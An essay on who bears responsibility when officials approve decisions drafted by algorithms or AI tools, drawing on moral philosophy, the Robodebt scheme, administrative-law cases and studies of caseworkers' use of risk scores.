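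The thought that someone else would do the work anyway can still be a good reason for staying in a bad job. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons but could get a post researching them. If he turns it down, a keener man will take it. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought that this left out George's special relation to his own actions. But even the utilitarian argument gives the caseworker a reason to stay only if she does the job better than her replacement would, which requires her to read the files rather than just click.

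### The problem of many hands

Several people contribute to most government decisions, and each may have a partial excuse. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Because officials contribute in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejects two easy solutions. One puts all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have had no means of knowing or changing what happened. The other spreads it over the whole organisation, so that the clerk who protested is held as responsible as the manager who ignored him.

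Thompson asks instead whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. She need not be the only cause or the most important one. Robert Nozick similarly denied that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left in it after someone has taken a share. The analyst is responsible for an address rule that fails for relatives, the manager for a workload of ninety files, and the caseworker for not opening this file. None of them becomes less responsible just by pointing to the others.

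Several small faults can add up to an enormous harm, and the blame each person deserves may then seem far too small for what happened. Thompson's method suggests asking who could have seen the faults adding up and had the power to change the arrangement. Failing to change it is a separate fault, and often a larger one.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame does not always go to the people who had control. Elish calls the person who absorbs it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it was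 shut. Much of the blame afterwards went to operator error.

It is unjust to blame a signer at all if no conscientious person in her conditions would have caught the mistake. It is also unjust to put all the blame on her when she deserves only some of it and people with far more control get none. In that case she has a fair complaint, even if every accusation against her is true.

Planted errors can help separate these cases. If careful colleagues with ninety files a day miss most of them, nobody should blame the caseworker for missing a real one. If they catch most and she catches hardly any, it is fair to blame her, but a manager who saw her results and did nothing deserves some blame too.

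### How people feel and assign blame

Experiments can test how responsible people feel and whom they blame, which may differ from how responsible they should feel and whom they should blame. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 online participants each watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into trouble. For each video, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, software had greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they picked. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among the groups that had a choice. Participants rejected all the actions in under 2 per cent of decisions.

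All six actions led to the final crash, so participants who could choose among them had no more power to prevent it than those with only one. Apparently, seeming to have a choice was enough to make them feel responsible. A department might do the same to its officials by offering them choices that make no difference, which the paper warns designers against. The experiment also suggests that making people feel responsible can conflict with getting the best decisions. In the earlier rounds, participants with one available action made the best decisions, because the software had left them only the right one. The participants were not trained overseers, though, and no real drone was at risk.

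Blaming others is different from feeling responsible oneself. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments in which 780 participants read about a hospital AI tool that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. In the first experiment, with 260 people, a nurse either had to authorise the tool's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the tool was running. Participants rated the responsibility of the nurse, the tool, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. They rated the nurse about the same whether she had to authorise decisions or could intervene. Their ratings of her changed greatly, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, only when she had no control.

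The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement passed the tests of tracking and tracing. When it failed them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but the nurse no less responsible. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

These results support only part of Elish's worry. Participants still blamed the person nearest to the harm when the design was bad, but they also blamed the board. They knew about all four candidates for blame, however, while someone who reads about a scandal in the news may hear only about the person who signed. No survey can settle the moral question of whether they should have blamed the nurse less. If nobody had told her what the tool could not do, she had a better excuse than a well-informed nurse, and a fair judge would take that into account.

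### When nobody is to blame

If everyone's excuse succeeds, there may be nobody left to blame. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) takes its definition of this responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap if a program, or anything else that can act but cannot bear responsibility, does something for which no one else is fully responsible, but for which a normal person would have been fully responsible had they done it.

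In their example, a government creates a new benefit for people of modest means and can have either officials or an AI system decide the applications. The argument that the AI system opens a gap has three steps:

1. The system is so complex and autonomous that the government cannot reasonably anticipate how it will respond in every case.
2. People are fully responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
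3. So nobody is fully responsible when the system wrongly refuses an applicant.

Critics trace the responsibility back to an earlier act. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when he crashes, but he did control his drinking, and the government likewise chose the system. This reply works well for errors the government could have expected, such as a rule about addresses that gives wrong results for relatives, but less well for a freak error that no reasonable test would have revealed.

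Mainz and colleagues argue that there is at least one reason to welcome responsibility gaps, which most writers on the subject want to prevent. Suppose the officials and the system would make equally many mistakes. Either way, some people would not get money the government owes them. But if the officials decide, some human beings also become responsible for wrongdoing, which may bring them punishment or a bad conscience. More controversially, Mainz and colleagues claim that being a wrongdoer is bad for a person even if it has no further consequences. Imagine a parent whose daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One attacked the other, who only defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which. It seems the parent should still hope, for Anna's sake, that Anna was not the attacker.

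John Danaher had already welcomed some responsibility gaps, arguing that machines can spare people the burden of tragic choices. The newer argument applies even when the choice is neither tragic nor a burden. It also covers a racist recruiter who enjoys rejecting black applicants, because his life too would go better if he did not do it.

One objection is that automation also prevents people from being responsible for good decisions. The paper's reply is that good and bad decisions do not simply cancel out. Suppose a right decision counts for plus ten and a wrong one for minus ten. One recruiter judges two applications correctly, and another judges three correctly but rejects a fourth out of prejudice. Both score twenty, but most people would rather be the first recruiter.

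The paper claims only that this is one reason among others. In benefit decisions, other reasons usually seem to outweigh it, since a claimant needs somebody who can answer him, and his rent matters more than an official's moral record. But the argument counts against a compulsory signature. If the caseworker cannot improve on the tool's decisions in the time she has, signing makes her a party to its mistakes without helping any claimant. The department should either give her time to judge, or stop asking for her signature and name somebody who answers for the system.

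### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019), the important approvals were for the system, not individual cases. The scheme took a person's yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income for the other half, would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight and would seem to have hidden A$13,000. Unless they could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before, the department demanded money back. Officials had previously used averaging only as a last resort, after looking for better evidence.

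Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* (Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek).

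Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March stated that it would not, and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he "chose not to inquire" why the advice had changed. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but the government kept it going until November 2019.

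Few individuals have faced formal consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) describes inquiries into 16 current and former officials, 12 of whom had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Four who still worked for the government received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The law does not allow sanctions against people who have left, but for five years they must disclose the breach if a government employer asks.

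The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concludes that two of them, both senior officials, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled officials of another department in 2015, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because prosecutors could not use key admissions from its investigation in court and the admissible evidence was too weak.

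In June 2026, Beach approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The government pays it, and victims should start to receive money before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The claimants had added a claim that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to it, but the case settled before that claim went to trial.

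Several of the five excuses came up in these inquiries. Senior officials said they had been too busy to attend to the scheme's risks, and one had received about 4,000 emails a month. The Australian Public Service Commission rejected this as a justification because senior people can delegate, set priorities and make time to think. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was more generous to Morrison, whose portfolio had 51 proposals in that year's budget. It accepted that ministers with that workload must rely on their departments' sign-off, which they treat as a kind of warranty.

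The two bodies differed partly because one asked whether officials had taken care, while the other asked mainly whether Morrison had been dishonest. But the anti-corruption body also denied that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. It argued that departments often disagree about a proposal at first and agree later, that Morrison was not a lawyer, and that he would probably have been reassured if he had asked.

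That the answer would have been reassuring is a poor excuse for not asking. An official cannot take credit for an answer he never sought, and a specific question might have made somebody explain the change of advice in writing. The Royal Commission seems to have the better argument here. A minister who has signed a document saying that a scheme needs a new law should ask why it no longer needs one. Not asking may be careless without being dishonest.

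Officials could not easily claim that they were following orders, because nobody seems to have given any. The officials who gave evidence on the point to the National Anti-Corruption Commission said that Morrison had never told them he wanted to avoid new legislation. The Royal Commission found that his drive for savings and his talk of being a "welfare cop on the beat" had nevertheless helped to create pressure that spread down the hierarchy. The Australian Public Service Commission heard that junior staff took a senior official's failure to answer as a sign that she knew about a problem and endorsed their approach.

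### What managers, designers and ministers owe

A person who approves a system decides many cases at once, and should take care in proportion. The Robodebt proposal involved 866,857 checks on benefit recipients. A caseworker who spent five minutes on each, for 450 minutes a day, would need more than 9,600 working days, or roughly forty years. A minister cannot look at all those cases, but he can ask whether the system is lawful, how often it is wrong and about whom, and what happens to people who do not reply. The National Anti-Corruption Commission suggests that such a proposal should go to ministers with a written opinion from an independent lawyer. It thinks that with competent independent advice, Robodebt would very likely have needed new legislation before going ahead, if it went ahead at all.

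A minister's duty continues after approval. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging while the scheme was running, and each of those decisions was a reason to review the scheme. A minister who properly relied on experts at the start can still be to blame for ignoring what happens later.

Designers owe the officials who sign off on a tool's decisions the information needed to disagree with it, including the kinds of case in which it tends to fail. If designers rely on officials to catch the tool's mistakes, they should find out whether the officials have time to do so. If an analyst knows that the address rule makes mistakes about relatives but mentions this only in a technical appendix, a caseworker who misses those mistakes has a better excuse than the analyst does.

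The Australian Public Service Commission says that managers who delegate tasks remain accountable for how they are done. They must give their staff the resources to do the job well and watch for signs that something is wrong. A manager who knows that his staff cannot read ninety files a day, but still demands a signature on every refusal, is asking them to vouch for work he knows they have not done. He deserves most of the blame for the refusals they get wrong.

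## How courts tell whether an official has decided

Long before computers did any of the work, courts had to deal with officials who signed work they had not done. A person who loses a grant or a visa can often ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but not whether the judges would have decided the same way. A decision can be unlawful because the official with the power to make it never really made it. Judges who strike down a decision on this ground are not blaming anyone, and the person who challenged it often gets only a new decision, which may go against them again. But to apply the rule, judges have to say what deciding consists of and how an outsider can tell whether it happened.

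### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute entitled the agents to a full hearing first. They complained that the Secretary had signed the order without reading the evidence or hearing their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this, if true, would be unlawful. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Under this rule, an examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift it, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise it himself.

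The case went back to a lower court, where the Secretary, Henry Wallace, had to testify about how he had worked. He had dipped into the bulky record, read the agents' written arguments and discussed the matter with his staff. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck the order down on other grounds, finding that the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that Wallace should never have had to testify about this. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared him to a judge, whom the parties may not cross-examine about how he reached his decision.

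The caseworker who refused a man's benefit without opening his file would have violated the 1936 rule, at least if the law gave him a right to a hearing. But the 1941 rule would normally stop his lawyer from asking her whether she had opened it. Since 1971 the Court has allowed exceptions to the 1941 rule, chiefly where officials left no formal findings or where there is a strong showing of bad faith.

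### Civil servants who decide for ministers

In 1942 the British government took over a food factory for wartime use. An assistant secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, handled the matter. The owners argued that the law gave the decision to the Commissioners of Works, which in practice meant the minister, and that the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene said that ministers have too many powers to exercise them all personally. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it, including for choosing an official who was too junior.

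Under the Carltona doctrine, an official may decide in a minister's name, but the duty to consider the matter then passes to that official. Lord Greene asked whether the assistant secretary had directed his own mind to the things the regulations made relevant, and was satisfied that he had. A caseworker who refuses claims in the Secretary of State's name is in the same position, and if she does not consider a claim, nobody has.

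Sometimes the law requires an official to decide personally, and even a senior stand-in cannot do it for them. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the 1975 convictions of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from internment. The legislation required the Secretary of State to consider each detention order himself, but a more junior minister had dealt with the order against Adams. The court gave weight to the seriousness of detaining people without trial.

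### Closed ears and borrowed decisions

An official can also give up a decision by settling it in advance, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. The British government used to pay grants towards industrial equipment, but had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with a great many applications may follow a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". British Oxygen lost because the ministry had listened to it.

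By this standard, a department may let a tool settle ordinary cases, but it may not ignore a claimant who has something to add. The brother's letter is the sort of thing Lord Reid had in mind. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that software can also fetter an official's discretion in a less obvious way. A statute may let her choose among several outcomes, but if her department only lets her accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation, she can no longer consider the alternatives, however carefully she reads the file.

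Acting under dictation is the related fault of letting somebody else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission and explained that his policy was not to release such land if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could consider his colleague's view, but he had given the Minister of Agriculture a veto and so had in effect let him make a decision that was the housing minister's to make.

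An official who treats a tool's recommendation as final does something similar, except that the recommendation does not come from another minister. The caseworker who believed the letter, and whose supervisor always refuses consent, might think that she too had acted under dictation. Her argument is rather weak in law, because she and her supervisor both act for the Secretary of State, and under *Carltona* the decision is the minister's whichever of them makes it. Her argument would be stronger if Parliament had given the decision to the holder of her own post.

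Lavender won largely because the minister had put the veto in writing. If he had written only that good farmland deserves protection, the company might never have learned about the veto.

### The duty to inquire

English judges have another test, which concerns what an official did more than what she thought. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) traces this test to *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers had threatened not to help. The Secretary of State thought the council could not choose the pupils in time, considered its plan unreasonable and ordered it to return to the previous council's scheme.

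The House of Lords sided with the council. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection procedure was a good one. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could make a tolerable selection without the teachers' help.

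Such steps are usually recorded in letters and minutes, so a court can check them without guessing at anyone's thoughts. But the standard is low. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

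The caseworker who never opened the file would probably fail even this test. The letter was in her department's records, it was central to the claim, and she could have read it in a few minutes.

### Counting a minister's minutes

Australian judges have come closest to examining an official's actual thinking. In 1994 the minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years to protect sites sacred to Aboriginal women. The law required him to consider a report and the several hundred representations attached to it. Some of the material was in envelopes marked for women only, so he had a woman on his staff read it instead.

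In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court held that Tickner had not considered the representations as the law required. Chief Justice Michael Black wrote that considering a document takes "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Staff could help the minister, for example by sorting the material, but they could not consider it for him. Tickner had a decent motive for not reading the envelopes, but this did not change the result. A court can therefore find an official's consideration inadequate without finding him lazy or indifferent.

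In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the judges applied this test by comparing how much the immigration minister had to read with how long he had to read it. He had personally cancelled the visas of two men. The documents ran to hundreds of pages, and the evidence showed that he had at most 43 minutes between receiving them and signing both decisions. He did not give evidence about how he had spent that time. The judges inferred that he could not have engaged with the material as the law required, and set both decisions aside.

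The High Court of Australia has since been more cautious. In *Plaintiff M1/2021* (2022), it warned judges against using phrases such as "active intellectual process" to review whether a decision was right. In *Minister for Immigration v McQueen* (2024), it held that a minister need not always read a person's representations himself if his department has summarised them accurately and fully enough. That seems sensible for a busy minister, but it makes his decision depend on the summary. If the summary leaves out the brother's letter, a minister who relies on it has not considered the letter, however hard he thought about the rest.

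The time an official took over a decision is better evidence that he did not think about it than that he did. The minister could not have read the documents in 43 minutes, but if he had kept them on his desk for a week, nobody would have known whether he opened them.

### When a computer writes the letter

The Australian requirement that a decision involve thought had an odd result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent Pintarich a letter stating that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid, the office asked for more interest and said it had never decided to waive it. An official had entered some details into a computer system that generated letters from a template, and had not seen Pintarich's letter before it was sent.

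Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, to make a decision an official must reach a conclusion through a mental process and then do something that expresses it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines can carry out part or all of the process without any human thought. He also worried about the consequences if an agency could issue a formal letter, let a citizen act on it, and later disown it because the official had been thinking something else.

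Kerr seems right about the danger. The citizen has only the letter and cannot see into the official's mind. If a letter's validity depends on thoughts known only to the agency, the agency has a choice that the citizen lacks. But the majority's rule does not necessarily rule out thoughtless decisions. The official in *Pintarich* did not mean to waive the interest, while the caseworker who clicks "approve" on an unopened file does mean to refuse the claim. A court could hold that she reached a conclusion, if a very poorly informed one. If it held that she had not, the claimant might have no decision to challenge.

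A Canadian judge avoided the question in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). Visa officers in Canada use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that collects details from many applications so that officers can process them faster. An Iranian applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that software had really made the decision. Justice Henry Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it, with input assembled by artificial intelligence. (The immigration department maintains that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence.) Brown held that what mattered was whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether such tools were used. He thought that holding otherwise would put process above substance.

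This approach would help the man with the letter, because a refusal that ignores the main contrary evidence is unreasonable on its face, and the court need not find out which of the four caseworkers signed it. But the court will uphold a refusal that can be defended on paper, even if nobody considered the case. Anyone who believes that a person is owed a judgment, and not just a defensible result, will see this as a loss.

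### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American federal agency that funds projects such as history books, archives and documentaries. In early April 2025 it ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in letters bearing the signature of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and several grant holders sued. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them without a trial in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. American judges may do this when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter.

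Congress gave the power to make these grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally wait for the advice of a council made up mostly of private citizens. Expert panels and staff assess each application before the council does. Chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreeing this often isn't in itself rubber-stamping, because the chairs knew that several qualified people had already read each application.

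The terminations came about differently. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the agency's staff had already rated its grants by their connection with DEI and related themes. Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin each answer with yes or no and explain it in under 120 characters.

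Fox did not tell ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not look at the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project on war literature with veterans in West Texas.

Fox copied these explanations into the lists he sent to McDonald, who did not know they came from ChatGPT. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose own stated rationale showed no connection with DEI. In the same email he wrote, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff then drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

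### Who had decided

The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had decided. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon thought no reasonable person could accept this given the documents. Fox and Cavanaugh had drawn up the lists and overruled him. McDonald could not say why some grants had survived and others had not. Two of his senior colleagues had told grant holders at the time that DOGE was responsible. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf" and found that his only decision was to let it appear there.

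Congress had given DOGE no power over the agency's grants, so the terminations were void. McMahon also held that they violated freedom of speech and the constitutional right to equal protection, because Fox had sorted projects by viewpoint and by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. The government suggested that ChatGPT had done any such sorting. She replied that once the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own.

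The judge did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary for lack of individual consideration, a claim under the general statute on administrative procedure, because it was unclear whether her court could hear it. She thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had supplied the answers Fox seemed to want, but this was conjecture, not a finding. The scholarly associations argued that messages DOGE staff and McDonald had failed to preserve would have supported their case. She allowed that they might be right, but found no proof that anyone had deleted messages to keep them out of court. Her order cancelled the terminations but did not require the agency to pay out the money at once. Other courts need not follow her ruling, because she is a trial judge.

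In this case, people without the authority to decide made the decisions in place of the official who had it. Fox told the plaintiffs' lawyers under oath that he agreed with ChatGPT about several of the projects, including a documentary on a massacre of Black Americans. But he had never read the applications, so he had assessed very little of what he was agreeing to.

ChatGPT may also have mattered less than the publicity suggests. McMahon certified a separate group of plaintiffs whose grants ended without any DEI label. Fox and Cavanaugh were also ending grants because they had been awarded under Biden, so a "no" from ChatGPT did not protect these plaintiffs. It would be inaccurate to say that people relied too much on a machine if they disregarded its answer when it didn't suit them.

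McDonald's position is closer to that of the caseworker who read the letter and disagreed. He objected to part of the list, as Weber would want, but this did not relieve him of responsibility, because Fox and Cavanaugh had no authority over the decision. Fox had hinted that the terminations would go ahead with or without him, so refusing might not have saved any grants. But he could still have refused to let his name be used, and then 1,400 people would not have received letters suggesting that their grants had been ended by the official Congress had chosen. He seems responsible for the use of his name, even if, as McMahon found, he was powerless over the rest.

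### Whether officials must inquire into the tool

None of these cases settles how much an official must know about a tool before she relies on it. Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty already covers this, and that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable steps include finding out whether the system suits the purpose and how reliable it is, as well as getting the facts of the individual case. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. He thinks the duty matters most when a human is involved enough that the decision falls outside data protection law's special safeguards for fully automated decisions.

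His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for a rational decision.
2. What it needs depends on the circumstances, including what it relies on.
3. A machine-learning system finds patterns in old cases and applies them to new ones, so its output is only as good as its data, design and testing.
4. An authority that relies substantially on such an output may therefore need to know about those things to decide rationally.

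According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a council that cannot explain where a key input came from, or how good it is, may struggle to defend its decision under *Tameside*.

Fox's use of ChatGPT is an example of what the argument would cover. English law did not apply to him, but he fell short of Lord Diplock's standards in two ways. He asked whether projects related "at all" to DEI, which the agency's statute did not make relevant to ending a grant, and he took no steps to find out what the answers meant. The caseworker who checked her tool's record did better. It is harder to say whether she also needed to know its record for relatives at one address, but it seems more reasonable to expect the department to find that out once than to expect every caseworker to do so.

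Huq reports that Paul Craig, a leading scholar of English administrative law, argues in *Administrative Law* (2025) that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that courts should ask only whether any reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. He suggests that judges look more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can be demanding enough, because information about the system may become so central that no rational authority would go ahead without it.

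The two approaches can give different results in middling cases. Suppose a department has a supplier's assurance that its tool is 95 per cent accurate, but has never tested the tool on relatives who share an address. Further testing would plainly have been sensible, but *Plantagenet Alliance* held that a sensible inquiry is not necessarily required, so a judge who follows Huq could quite easily find for the department. On Craig's approach, the judge would look at whether the assurance was actually good enough. Judges' lack of statistical training is a reason to hesitate over this approach, but they hear expert evidence on harder subjects. Where the decision takes away somebody's liberty or sole income, Craig appears to have the better case.

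English courts may be starting to require more inquiry from officials in at least one area, for reasons unrelated to computers. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) says a recent case suggests that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry than people had thought when she makes some decisions to detain migrants. If a court can require more of a minister because detention is at stake, it could presumably require more of a department that uses an untested tool for equally grave decisions.

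### What a court can see

All these tests depend on evidence, and courts start by presuming that officials have done their duty. In American law this is called the presumption of regularity, and it holds unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. English law has a similar presumption. Courts presume this for a practical reason: no government could prove in every case that each official had read each file. But the presumption developed when a person normally handled each decision, and someone who had written a refusal had probably at least looked at the claim. A click approving a refusal drafted by software gives much less reason to assume this.

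The humanities case shows how much effort it can take to overcome the presumption. The government first produced 27 documents as its full record of the terminations. None of them explained who had chosen the grants or how, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also question McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh under oath, a practice the Supreme Court had deplored in 1941. Without these additions, a judge would have had only a signed letter and the first 27 documents. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) credits the new documents and testimony with revealing the role of DOGE's staff.

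Few people can bring a case like that. A claimant who has lost a few hundred pounds is unlikely to sue, and he may not know he has grounds to. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them or their rights, and that it is often unclear why a system produced a given result. If the claimant can appeal to a tribunal, he will usually do that instead. The tribunal can look at the letter and pay him without needing to ask whether the caseworker ever opened the file. Courts will therefore examine how officials decide less often as the appeal system improves.

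Courts mostly look at one decision at a time, while a fault in a program can recur in every case it handles. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists this difference in scale among the features that will require administrative law to become more nuanced, along with the opacity of algorithms and their reliance on correlation instead of cause. The Law Commission has acknowledged that judicial review may not be well suited to scrutinising automated decisions.

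Software does make the court's task easier in one respect. There was no record of how long a minister in 1943 spent on a file, but a case-management system can record when an official opened each document and when she clicked "approve". If the log showed that the caseworker had approved all ninety refusals in six minutes, an average of four seconds each, a judge could draw the same inference as in *Carrascalao* without questioning her. A log for the whole office could show whether anyone there ever opens the letters.

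Departments do not have to keep such logs for this purpose, and officials who know about the logs can make them misleading. For example, a caseworker could leave each file on the screen for five minutes while she answers her email. Judges would then need evidence of what officials do when the system's recommendation is wrong.

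## What caseworkers do with scores and recommendations

Agencies usually know how often their staff change a tool's results, and the rate tends to be low. A low rate does not prove that staff are rubber-stamping. In Poland, staff used a good deal of judgment even though the rate was low, but not all of that judgment was to their credit.

### Polish job counsellors

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor chose the other sixteen from fixed lists while interviewing the person. The profile determined what help someone could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could get almost no help, and they had no right of appeal.

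Counsellors could change a profile, but they seldom did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures from 2015 that put the share of changed profiles at 0.58 per cent. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur 2025) gives the share only as below 4 per cent. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, which she did not need if she agreed with the program, and an on-screen warning reminded her that the system recorded every change. She also had little time, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes and the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people.

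Yet almost half the counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Some also influenced results less visibly, through the answers they chose. The list of reasons someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the program calculated. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) counts such workarounds among the reasons counsellors who were critical of the program seldom overruled it openly.

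Counsellors who steered the answers were exercising judgment rather than rubber-stamping, since the result depended on what they made of the jobseeker. But the profile looked like the program's work, and the jobseeker could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. A counsellor who steers the answers is just as responsible for the outcome as one who openly overrides the result, but is much harder to question because an open override leaves a written reason.

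The Polish figures cannot show how many errors counsellors missed, because it is unclear what would have counted as an error. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to divide the unemployed into three groups in the proportions 20–60–20, later 15–70–15. They also found that it had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work, so counsellors had no such estimate to correct.

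### Spanish police and VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer enters her answers to a set of questions into a program called VioGén, which returns a risk level from none to extreme. The protection she gets depends on that level. Officers may change the level, but they keep it in 95 per cent of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, had to examine the system from outside because the Spanish ministry never took up its offer of an internal audit.

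In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, who lived in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes her case, though it also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

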